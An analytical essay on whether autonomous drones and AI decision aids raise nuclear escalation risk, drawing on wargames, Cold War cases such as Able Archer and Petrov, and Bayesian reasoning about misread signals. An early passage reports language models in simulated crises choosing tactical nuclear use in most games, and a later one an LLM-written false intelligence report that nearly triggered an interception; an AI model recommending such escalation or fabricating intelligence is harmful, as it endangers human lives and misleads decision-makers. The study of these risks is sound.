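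A game that Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran in autumn 2025 gave the players more control over the machines. Keating took part, alongside political staffers and China specialists in Washington. They played senior Chinese military leaders in a crisis over Taiwan and had to decide whether to activate an AI system that coordinated their ships' defences. The system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. Every group required a human order before the system could fire, and kept that requirement as the crisis worsened. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans on a US ship, which brought China and the United States close to war.

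The malfunction was scripted, so the game can't show how often such systems fail. It suggests that experienced people may be reluctant to give up control even under pressure, but the players were Americans imagining Chinese decisions, and they faced no real missiles. Requiring human approval helps less if the person trusts the machine too much.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini in charge of the countries themselves in simulated nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that none ever chose accommodation or surrender.

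League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute and avoided war in the first two versions of the game, even after one state received extra tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, League and Dawson told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. The cause of the difference is uncertain, because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let their players write their own moves, whereas Payne's players chose from a menu.

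Neither experiment tested a drone attacking radars, so neither should raise an estimate for A's campaign much. They are more relevant if A or B lets a language model recommend military responses. An analyst should then ask what objective the model has, because League and Dawson's result suggests that the objective could matter a great deal.

### Restraint that B cannot read

If A's pilots fly over a nuclear launcher and do not attack it, B's officers may conclude that A is avoiding nuclear targets. If a drone does the same, its software may have followed a rule or failed to recognise the launcher, so B's officers would find it harder to treat its behaviour as a decision by A's leaders.

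In the RAND game, players changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. Outside a game, an opponent might not receive that signal, because it cannot readily verify how autonomous the systems are. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those showing that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

Software can also remove restraint without anyone intending it. Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies gave Keating the example of an American attempt to hit a Chinese target with a conventional missile fired from very far away. If the launch failed, an AI system might assign the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This could be efficient, but it might leave China seconds instead of minutes to judge whether the attack was nuclear. A human planner might have decided against using the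 submarine for that reason.

In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran games that offer some evidence of how people react when they do not understand an opponent's AI. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the organisers randomly divided them into two groups, gave both the same crisis between fictional nuclear powers, and varied only what each group knew about the rival's AI. In the last round, the rival attacked early-warning radars, satellites and airfields with conventional weapons, including drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it.

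The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation, but players who did not know the rival's AI capabilities chose stronger conventional responses. Uncertainty about A's machines might therefore lead B to hit back harder even if it did not make B's leaders expect a nuclear attack. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in perceived nuclear risk. It also covered AI across the rival's government and armed forces rather than autonomous weapons specifically.

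### The case that uncrewed weapons calm crises

The best evidence for a calming effect comes from the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg. In seven wargames with 28 players who had military experience, teams planned a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams lost a drone, and three lost an aircraft with four people on board. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports that none of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while all the teams that lost a crew did. If three of the seven teams were going to propose strikes whatever they lost, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew would be one in 35.

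Real incidents fit this pattern. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of air strikes. In March 2023, a Russian fighter brought down an American drone over the Black Sea, and the United States did not retaliate with force. Shugart suggests that uncrewed systems can add a "half-rung" to the escalation ladder, a step less serious than one that risks people.

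But these examples concern the state that loses a drone. They suggest that A will react more calmly if B shoots down its drones, which would help contain the war, but not that B will react calmly when drones destroy its radars and kill their crews. Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drone attacks are also less likely to affront the target's honour. That might make B's leaders less angry, but they could still fear losing their nuclear forces.

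Cheap drones may also lead A to take more risks. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports Lin-Greenberg's finding that drones make leaders willing to use force in more situations, though the resulting clashes do not necessarily escalate. A might send drones over forests full of nuclear launchers where it would never send pilots. Each flight could be less provocative than a crewed one, but B might see many more flights.

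Software may also follow target restrictions more consistently than people do. Horowitz points out that tired, angry or poorly trained people make deadly mistakes, and that algorithms might reduce these mistakes. If A correctly identified the six radars that cover B's nuclear forces, it could program every drone to avoid them.

B might eventually notice that six of its 24 radars were not being hit. If A destroyed ten of the 24 at random, the chance of missing all six would be only about 2 per cent. B's analysts could reasonably infer that A was sparing them, unless those radars were better defended. Software that behaves consistently across many strikes could therefore give B some of the information that a single drone's behaviour does not.

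Uncrewed systems could also protect B's ability to retaliate. Horowitz suggests that nuclear-armed drones able to stay at sea or in the air for months might help countries with few nuclear platforms. Suppose B moved each of the 12 missiles on its submarine to its own uncrewed vessel. The submarine has about a 0.91 chance of surviving, and each vessel would have a 0.8 chance. B would expect to keep fewer missiles, 9.6 instead of 10.9, but it would almost certainly keep at least one if the vessels' chances were independent.

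B would then have to trust uncrewed vessels to receive orders and never launch without them. A shared software flaw or broken communications link could also disable all 12 at once. Horowitz thinks most states will avoid nuclear-armed drones if they expect to lose control over them. This possible benefit therefore does little now to offset the risk from A's conventional drones.

### Questions for the weapon's operator

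The label "autonomous" says little about how easily A can correct a mistake. An analyst can learn more by asking the drones' operator:

1. **Who can stop the weapon after launch?** The answer should name a post that someone occupies day and night. That person also needs to hear quickly when an officer discovers that a target serves nuclear forces.
2. **How soon will it stop?** The relevant time runs from the discovery of a mistake until the last drone obeys. If drones attack every four minutes and the order takes 20 minutes to reach them, about five more attacks will follow.
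3. **What does it do when the link is lost?** It might return, land, attack only a target that someone has already approved, or keep searching for anything in its assigned class. The last option carries the greatest risk of a mistake that nobody can stop.

A could program its drones to break off after 15 minutes without contact. In the ceasefire example, A could then expect less than one further attack instead of about eight, even if all 30 drones had only just lost their links. But B could then protect its radars and launchers by jamming the drones, so A's commanders would have a strong reason to remove the limit once the war began. The operator should therefore say who has the authority to change the limit.

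The answers also need to be backed by tests with the links jammed. In the Hoover game, the players had chosen the setting that required a human order, but their system fired without one.

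## Estimating what the attacked state would believe

Unlike State A's commanders, State B's leaders do not know which targets A's drones are allowed to attack or who can stop them. They have to infer A's purpose from what the drones hit and where they fly, and they will act on their conclusion even if it is wrong. Anyone assessing A's campaign therefore needs a separate estimate of what B's leaders would believe, in which A's real ability to find missiles is only one input.

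### Why fear can exceed the danger

Governments plan for the worst partly because some mistakes would do them far more harm than others. Suppose dispersing its launchers does B 1 unit of harm, counting accidents, wear and the alarm it causes abroad. If A is trying to disarm B, dispersal prevents 50 units of harm. Dispersal is then worthwhile whenever B's leaders put the chance of a disarming strike above 2 per cent. They might order it while thinking that A is almost certainly fighting an ordinary conventional war, so the order would be poor evidence of what they believe.

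B's leaders may mistake a precautionary assumption for a finding. A planner on B's staff might assume, to be safe, that A can find every launcher. If the next briefing leaves out "to be safe", B's leaders will hear that A can find every launcher. Past surprise attacks make such a claim easier to accept. According to Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the Soviet Union's senior commanders in the 1980s had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941, and guarding against another was at the core of Soviet doctrine.

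B's leaders also cannot inspect A's software, which can find nuclear launchers as well as conventional ones because both use the same vehicle. The boundary of the drones' search area protects 42 of B's 48 nuclear launchers, and A could redraw that boundary with a software update. Even if A handed over a copy of the code, B could not check that the drones were running it.

Finally, A would prepare for a conventional air campaign much as it would for a disarming strike, by mapping B's launchers, suppressing its radars and disrupting its communications. Weapons can be just as ambiguous. Miles reports that Soviet officials saw the accuracy of two new American missiles, the MX and the Trident D-5, as evidence that the United States planned to destroy Soviet nuclear forces and their command systems. They feared that the missile defences President Reagan announced in 1983 would then stop any surviving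 Soviet missiles.

A's planners will tend to underestimate all this because they know what they intend. In *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticised American intelligence for this habit, calling it a grave error to assume that because Americans knew the United States was not going to start a world war, Soviet leaders would know it too.

### Geist on surveillance and deception

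The RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued that surveillance can cause this kind of fear even without a weapon attached. Geist and the engineer Andrew Lohn held workshops for specialists in AI and in nuclear strategy, and published the results in 2018. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* recounts that many of the AI specialists doubted the technology would be good enough by 2040 to matter much in nuclear decisions. The strategists replied that it did not have to work, because a state that merely thought its rival's system could find its missiles would respond as though it could. Geist warned that people who expect to lose if they hesitate might get "itchier trigger fingers", even with humans in control.

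The argument describes plausible reactions without estimating how common they would be. It requires B's leaders to believe only that A's surveillance *might* work, and they can easily find support for that. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, writes that AI, combined with phone hacking, drones and sensors in space, now makes it possible to track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. The published evidence on launchers and submarines is much less alarming, but B's staff might think it prudent to believe Bracken, a Yale professor, over sceptics whose calculations cover one sensor at a time.

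Geist's later book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), gives more weight to how a defender could use AI. It argues that AI could increase uncertainty in war as well as reduce it. A defender could use AI to plan decoys, false signals and misleading movements, leaving an attacker with more data but still no confidence about where the missiles are. Such an attacker has good reason not to try a disarming strike.

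Deception protects B's launchers more than it reassures B, because B can't see what A sees and so doesn't know whether its decoys are working. If A's drones fly past a decoy and circle over a real launcher, B's officers may conclude that A can tell all the decoys from the real launchers, even if the drones were just lucky. A could encourage this belief to make B lose confidence in its arsenal and give in. That bluff would be risky, because a frightened B might instead disperse its launchers or delegate the authority to fire them.

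### What Soviet intelligence looked for

The Soviet programme VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", is the best-documented attempt to detect a coming disarming strike from scattered signs. Many documents call it RYaN. According to a CIA study (1997), the effort began in 1981, when Soviet intelligence services went on alert to watch for American preparations. They saw the balance of power, or "correlation of forces", turning against the Soviet Union.

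Part of the work was a hunt for indicators. In February 1983 the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent some of its foreign posts a preliminary list. Miles describes what the programme's designers wanted to watch:

- officials leaving dinners abruptly, full car parks at government buildings and former presidents arriving in Washington;
- extra maintenance on nuclear missiles and the issue of protective suits to troops;
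- blood drives, checks on fallout shelters and museums moving their collections;
- large transfers of money to neutral countries and the mass slaughter of livestock.

The list reached its final length of 292 indicators only in 1986.

The other part was a computer model. According to the Advisory Board, a special KGB unit ran it to measure the correlation of forces and warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the Board as saying that the model had over 40,000 weighted elements and that Soviet leaders were "highly dependent" on it.

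A score of this kind can mislead even if every observation is accurate. A budget crisis in Washington could fill the car parks, keep officials at work late and pull them out of dinners, and an observer might count these as three separate indicators. The KGB made this worse by requiring its posts to pass on alarming information even if they doubted it, so a single rumour could reach Moscow from several cities. The Advisory Board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which anxious leaders asked for more reports, which made them more anxious.

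The programme's influence in 1983 is less certain. Miles found East German records showing that it was still a research project. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, thought it was a waste of time. These records are better evidence about the state of the computer model than the Board's later reconstruction is, but they contain less information about the reports from KGB posts, which didn't need a computer.

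### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO commanders rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in Able Archer, the exercise that ended NATO's annual autumn manoeuvres. In the script, Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO responded with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities, then launched an all-out attack when those strikes failed to stop the advance.

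Some Soviet forces responded. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) reports intercepted signals showing that one Soviet air army's alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising American readiness in return. In a memorandum that the Archive later obtained, he wrote that if he had known how far the Soviet preparations had gone, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given".

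The claim that Soviet leaders believed the exercise was cover for a real attack comes mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Gordievsky recalled that Moscow sent urgent telegrams on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. In their 1984 estimates, American intelligence analysts rejected the idea of a genuine scare. In 1990 the Advisory Board, after more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, concluded that the estimates had been far too confident. It judged that key Soviet leaders really had feared a sudden American attack, and that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The Board was more careful about the exercise itself, writing that Soviet military leaders *may* have been seriously concerned and that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge.

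Miles rejects the claim that the exercise nearly led to war. No one has found the telegrams. Gorbachev, then a member of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, said that the exercise never came to its attention. When the Politburo met on 15 November, it discussed domestic business, although it had held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner. According to Miles, the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise script moved to nuclear use, when a state that thought the exercise was cover for a real attack would have been unlikely to relax. Miles also cites Soviet officers' willingness to dismiss a false missile alarm that September. In War on the Rocks (2021), Miles quotes the American estimate's point that Moscow raised the readiness of only selected air units, which a state expecting war would have been unlikely to do.

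Neither side of this debate has complete evidence. The Board interviewed nobody from the Soviet side, and the Russian archives that could settle the matter are mostly closed. Retired Soviet generals had reason to deny that they had panicked. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* reports that the US State Department removed 15 pages on the exercise from its official history. The Archive says some of the deleted records show that Soviet military leaders genuinely feared a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

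There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared the United States was gaining the *ability* to disarm them, and Miles largely accepts this, but there is only weak evidence that they thought an attack was *imminent* in November 1983. Separating these two beliefs removes much of the disagreement. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader at the time, had drawn the same distinction in 1981 as head of the KGB, when he said that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. An analyst should therefore not treat Able Archer as proof that a state will mistake routine military activity for an attack.

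It also offers little reassurance. East German intelligence had a spy at NATO headquarters, who reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened every hour to the circuits that would have carried a nuclear release order, and expected to recognise one. They knew much of the exercise's script in advance and had watched similar exercises in earlier years. B has no earlier war with A for comparison, and A is attacking its radars and a shared command post. A could easily destroy the sources that would have reassured B's leaders.

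The Board proposed that analysts facing such uncertainty list each plausible explanation and weigh it by both the probability that it is correct and the damage that would result from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984, analysts might reasonably have thought propaganda was the most likely explanation for Soviet behaviour, but wrongly dismissing real fear would have been far more dangerous than wrongly dismissing propaganda. A's analysts can apply the same method to B, and should expect B's analysts to apply it to A.

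### How AI analysis could assemble a false pattern

Soviet officials distrusted computers, which gave them a protection that B may lack. Miles quotes a senior party official who noted that American warning computers had mistaken flocks of geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and who thought Soviet systems deserved equal suspicion. Today's systems are much better, so officers have good reason to trust them, but that trust makes it less likely that anyone will catch the occasional serious error.

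Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports without checking it, or to overlook something because the machine did not flag it. In spring 2026, a machine's error spread widely after an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report. The report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which broke the story from unnamed sources, says that the report circulated across the American military during the war with Iran. The military prepared to intercept the ship by force, and officials found the mistake shortly before the operation (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated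 Intelligence Error*).

Biddle's title overstates what happened, since boarding a ship would not necessarily have led to war, and people caught the error. But they caught it only after forces had begun moving in response to the report. The false claim also concerned nuclear weapons and came in wartime, when officers had good reason to take it seriously.

B's staff could make a similar mistake about A even if every report were true. Suppose they ask their software to find evidence that A is preparing a disarming strike. It searches thousands of reports and returns the ones that fit: a destroyed radar near the silos, a drone over a forest, an intercepted order to A's submarines. A language model then summarizes these reports. The summary omits the hundreds of strikes with no nuclear connection because nobody asked about them. The officer who receives it orders more surveillance of the silos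 and forests, which then finds more of A's drones there.

Software that watches more indicators also tends to produce more false alarms. Suppose it tracks 292 indicators, as the Soviet programme eventually did, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on a given day. B would get about three false alarms a day and have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one. A daily summary that showed B's leaders only the alarms could frighten them every day.

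War would make those error rates much worse. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. A system trained on peacetime data will classify the simultaneous loss of several radars as extraordinary, even though such losses are routine by the second week of an air campaign. Engineers could retrain the system on data from the war, but there would be little of it at first, and none from a disarming strike, because nobody has carried one out against a nuclear-armed state.

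Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argue that current AI could contribute to nuclear war by amplifying the blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. The more reports arrive, the more B's leaders must rely on short summaries, which tend to leave out doubts and the fact that some reports share a source. An agreement between the American and Chinese presidents to keep AI out of launch decisions would not help, since a person could still base the final decision entirely on such a summary.

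### Whether better analysis would expose false alarms

AI could also correct these errors. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect unusual sensor behavior. Faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms, so detecting it would be valuable.

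These tools are best at determining whether something is there, but B's main problem is working out why A's drones are destroying radars. A perfect sensor would confirm every strike but leave B's leaders just as unsure of A's purpose. Agahi similarly argues that the meaning of a missile launch depends on a political and military context that AI may lack.

Software could still help B judge A's purpose if B designed it to look for innocent explanations. It could report that A had struck 18 radars with no nuclear role as well as the six that cover nuclear forces, or that three alarming reports all came from the same drone sighting. The American military is exploring a system that would find connections human analysts might miss between satellite, radar and other data. B would need a system that is equally good at finding when apparently separate facts have a single cause.

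### Three signs or one

Under Bayes' rule, the odds of an explanation after new evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false.

B's leaders start out believing there is a 1 per cent chance that A is trying to disarm them, or odds of 1 to 99. They then learn that A has destroyed radars covering B's silos, that A's drones are circling over forests where B hides nuclear launchers, and that A has hit the long-range radar that warns of missile attack. B's staff judge that each sign is five times as likely if A is trying to disarm B than if it is not.

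If the signs are independent, their ratios multiply to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The odds become 125 to 99, so B's leaders should put the chance of a disarming strike at 125/224, or 56 per cent. But A's conventional campaign could produce all three signs. A destroys radars to protect its aircraft, searches the forests for conventional launchers, and attacks the long-range radar because it tracks A's satellites. If seeing one sign makes the other two fully expected, whether or not A is attempting a disarming strike, all three together are only as strong evidence as one. The odds are then 5 to 99, and the chance is about 5 per cent.

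| How B's staff treat the signs | Combined ratio | Belief that A seeks to disarm B |
|---|---|---|
| As three independent signs | 125 | 56% |
| As partly linked: one counts fully, the other two have a ratio of 1.5 each | 11.25 | 10% |
| As one sign | 5 | 5% |

B's staff could have read every photograph correctly and still reached the wrong figure by treating the radar strikes and the drones over the forests as independent evidence. They are independent only if learning about the strikes makes the drones no more likely, both when A is trying to disarm B and when it is not. That condition fails during an air campaign, because an attacker that has cleared away the radars will send drones through the gap whatever its purpose.

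### Detecting the double counting

An analyst should start by tracing each sign back to the original observation. Two agencies may both report drones over the forests because both received the same radar track, and a language model may then cite their reports as confirming each other even though they rest on a single observation.

Separate observations can still share a cause, so the next step is to estimate how likely the drones would be if A were fighting only a conventional war and had already struck the radars. B's own records can help. Suppose that in the first 30 days of the war, A attacked radars on 12 days, and its drones appeared over the forests on ten of those days but on only three of the other 18. The drones were present on about 83 per cent of the days with radar strikes. If B's staff think a disarming strike would bring them 95 per cent of the time, the right ratio for the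 drones is 0.95/0.83, or about 1.1, instead of 5. This assumes that A was fighting a conventional war during those 30 days. If A had been preparing a disarming strike all along, the records would make its preparations look normal.

A sign that B observes may also be a response to B's own actions. If B disperses its launchers and A sends more drones to find them, the extra drones are a response to the dispersal. Counting them as new evidence of A's original purpose would recreate the cycle that the Advisory Board described. Perroots's advice in 1983 may have prevented such a cycle, since Soviet observers could have seen an American alert as another step towards war.

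The most useful check is to look for signs of a disarming strike that a conventional campaign would not produce. A would probably ready its own nuclear forces, in case some of B's missiles survived. Suppose the chance of seeing this is 80 per cent if A seeks to disarm B and 10 per cent if it does not. If B looks and finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. That would cut a belief of 5 per cent to about 1 per cent, and even the mistaken 56 per cent to about 22 per cent. But finding nothing is informative only if B could have seen the preparations, so B learns nothing if A has blinded the satellites B would use to look.

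A's analysts can estimate whether B's staff would do this work. They should look at whether B's agencies brief the leaders separately, whether officers must pass on alarms they doubt, and whether B's software lists the sources behind its conclusions. If they put the chance that B's staff would treat the three signs as independent at one in three, they should put the chance that B's leaders would believe a disarming strike more likely than not at about the same. A should expect B to disperse its launchers whether or not B's staff make this mistake, because even the correct figure of 5 per cent is above the 2 per cent at which dispersal was worthwhile.

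## Estimating the pressure to launch before an attack lands

A 2 per cent chance of a disarming strike would justify dispersing State B's launchers, but not firing them. How sure B's leaders would need to be before firing depends on what they would lose by waiting. Whether they could become that sure depends partly on how long they had to study the incoming weapon, which would be minutes for a ballistic missile but hours for a drone.

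### From detection to order

Before the warheads arrive, a state that launches on warning has to detect the heat of the missile launch by satellite, send an alert to a command centre, confirm the attack by radar, decide to respond, and get the order to crews in time for them to fire. The most detailed recent figures are for China. In December 2025 the Pentagon said that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch, and that an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) notes that China would apparently check the alert against ground radars, much as the United States and Russia do.

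Waiting for radar uses up most of the flight. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, cites Chinese reports that the radars have a range of about 4,000 kilometres. A warhead on an intercontinental path covers roughly 7 kilometres a second, so a radar near the target would detect it only about ten minutes before impact. Suppose the flight takes 30 minutes, the satellite alert arrives after four, and crews need another four to receive an order and launch their missiles. Leaders would have 22 minutes to decide if they acted on the satellite alert alone, but only about six if they waited for radar. If a submarine fired a missile from closer in, with a flight time of 14 minutes, they would have six minutes at most, even without waiting for radar.

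### American, Chinese and Russian postures

The United States keeps its silo missiles ready to launch within minutes, but it can wait to respond because its submarines at sea would survive an attack on the silos. Its 2022 policy review reserved nuclear use for "extreme circumstances", a phrase vague enough to cover a conventional attack on American warning satellites.

Another review was under way in 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), senior officials said in August that it would recommend more options for limited nuclear war and leave declared policy unchanged. NBC News reported that it would also give less weight to damage limitation. If so, American leaders would have less reason to strike early while they could still limit damage. But more short-range nuclear weapons would give an opponent more reason to wonder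 whether an approaching aircraft or cruise missile was carrying one.

China is moving towards launch on warning. It used to store its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate only after an attack had landed. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to an estimated 620, and that China has built about 320 silos since 2020. Zhang attributes the growth mainly to China's fear that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could defeat a small arsenal. A larger force should reduce the pressure to launch early, since more of it would survive an attack.

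However, the Pentagon thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos, and that the missiles are "very likely" meant for what China calls early warning counterstrike, as Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US ‘increasingly vulnerable’* reports. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm the loading, though the Pentagon may have other intelligence. Chinese crews did at least practise in December 2024, when they launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, according to Erickson (2025) in *The Pentagon’s New China Report*. The Pentagon also mentions silo lids that malfunctioned, which could matter a great deal to a force with only minutes to fire.

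Gorgoń puts the number of China's early-warning satellites at three to five and says that losing even one could leave the warning system blind. An opponent that disabled a satellite early in a conventional war could therefore remove much of the warning that China's new posture depends on.

In a November 2025 white paper, China repeated its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. A Chinese military textbook from 2013 treats launching after a confirmed enemy nuclear launch as consistent with the pledge. In 2019 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said it was not. Under either reading, China would need to know the attack was nuclear, but a satellite that detects exhaust cannot identify the missile's warhead. American officers face the same difficulty, because the Pentagon believes China has fielded the DF-27, a conventional missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres.

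Russia's published doctrine is the most explicit about conventional attacks. The version that President Putin approved in November 2024 added that Russia might use nuclear weapons if it has "reliable information" that an opponent has begun a "massive launch" of air and space weapons and that the weapons have crossed the Russian border (translation in Kimball, 2024, *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*). The listed weapons include aircraft, cruise missiles and drones, and none has to carry a nuclear warhead.

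*Russia's Updated Nuclear Doctrine Isn't a Blueprint for Weapons Use* (Grajewski, 2024) connects this condition with launch on warning and with Putin's long-standing fear of a strike on the Russian leadership. Grajewski translates "reliable" as "verified", but under either translation the test is whether many weapons have taken off and crossed the border. Russian radar operators could be certain of both during an ordinary air raid without knowing its purpose.

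An older condition may be more relevant to a campaign like State A's. It covers an attack on government or military sites whose disruption would undermine Russia's nuclear response. Russia Matters' *New Principles of Russia’s Nuclear Deterrence Liberalize Conditions for Use, Unsurprisingly* shows that the wording is the same in the 2020 and 2024 versions. This condition requires neither a massive launch nor reliable information, so a single drone that disabled a warning radar could arguably meet it.

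Meeting a condition in the doctrine does not commit Russia to anything. Grajewski regards the doctrine mainly as a tool for frightening opponents and doubts that Putin would consult it before deciding. Putin reportedly considered using nuclear weapons in 2022 in circumstances that the doctrine of the time did not cover. He has not used them in response to Ukraine's drone raids since. The doctrine is therefore better evidence of what worries Russian officials than of what they would do.

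The doctrine does not seem to have changed in 2026. *Россия расширила условия ядерной доктрины* (Savenko, 2026), a Russian article from December, still treats the 2024 text as current and notes that the president decides each case and that the text gives no numerical measure of a "critical" threat. Two statements from that autumn support reducing nuclear danger, but neither makes any missile slower to launch. In October, Putin said it was essential that weapons of mass destruction never be used, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment* (2026). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks.

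| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Keeps the option | Is building the capability | Keeps the option |
| Nuclear response to a conventional attack | Possible in "extreme circumstances" | Contrary to its no-first-use pledge | Possible under several published conditions |
| Changes in 2026 | Review under way; declared policy to stay the same | None found in declared policy | None found in the published doctrine |

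China has also continued to build, and *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) describes a network of new military sites around the silos. An attacker might have conventional military reasons to hit these sites, but Chinese officers could easily mistake the strikes for an attack on the silos themselves.

### Drones and the slower clock

A drone flying at 180 km/h takes five hours to cover 900 kilometres. A cruise missile takes a little over an hour, and a ballistic missile about ten minutes. In five hours B's leaders could telephone A, compare reports from several radars and see what the first drones hit. They would lose little by waiting, because a drone with ordinary explosives can destroy a launcher or a radar but not a whole missile force.

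The losses can still add up. Suppose A's drones destroy 5 per cent of B's remaining mobile nuclear launchers every day. B would have about 46 of its 48 launchers after one day, 23 after two weeks and ten after a month. B would never lose more than two or three missiles out of 100 by waiting one more day, so it would have a poor reason to launch on any given day. After a month, however, it would have lost most of the launchers without any single day forcing it to decide whether to launch.

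Pressure could increase suddenly if B's leaders believed they needed a minimum number of missiles to get enough warheads through A's defences. If that minimum were 60, B would need eight mobile missiles in addition to the 52 in its silos and submarine, and would fall below the minimum after about five weeks. A's commanders would have no way of knowing when that happened.

Slow weapons can also leave less time to deal with fast ones. If A's drones destroy B's long-range radar, B has no second sensor to check a satellite alert. Its leaders would have to choose between launching on the satellite alert alone and waiting for the first explosion. They might then find it very hard to dismiss a false alarm that they would have dismissed before the war.

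### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell the high command. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, not missile exhaust.

Petrov doubted the alarm largely because it showed so few missiles. According to Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, he understood that a real American attack would involve a massive salvo, not just a few missiles. His reasoning resembles weighing evidence by a likelihood ratio. If a malfunction would produce about five false missiles half the time, and a real first strike would begin with so few only one time in 100, the report cuts the odds of a real strike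 relative to a malfunction by a factor of 50.

Kania suggests that a more trusting officer might have led to nuclear war. That is possible, but Petrov did not control any missiles. His superiors would have had to believe the report, and Soviet ground radars would have detected nothing. The incident is good evidence that a warning system can fail badly and a person can catch the failure, but much weaker evidence of how close the world came to war.

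Petrov's test would not help B much against drones. An ordinary air campaign may involve hundreds of drones in one night, so B can infer little from their number about whether A is trying to disarm it. The Russian condition about a "massive" launch has the same weakness, since it applies to large attacks just as large conventional attacks are becoming common. B's officers would learn more by checking whether A was also launching ballistic missiles or preparing its own nuclear forces.

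Automation bias could also keep an officer from doubting an alarm the way Petrov did. Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They did worse than people with no aid, because they missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and instruments that were working perfectly. The participants were not missile officers, but an officer with six minutes to decide would have even less opportunity to check the alarm.

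### A rule for launching early

Suppose B's leaders think there is a probability *p* that a real disarming strike is under way. Let *F* be the cost of launching on a false alarm, and *D* the cost of waiting when the attack is real, compared with launching in time. The expected cost of launching is then (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected cost of waiting is *pD*. Launching is better only if *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

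*p* > *F*/(*F* + *D*).

If *F* is 9 and *D* is 1, B's leaders should launch only if they are more than 90 per cent sure. If *D* rises to 3, the threshold falls to 75 per cent. *D* depends on how many missiles B expects to keep. It might be 1 if B expects to keep 64, and 3 if it expects to keep only 12. An attacker that makes B's missiles more vulnerable therefore lowers the certainty at which B would fire, even if B's beliefs about the attacker's intentions stay the same.

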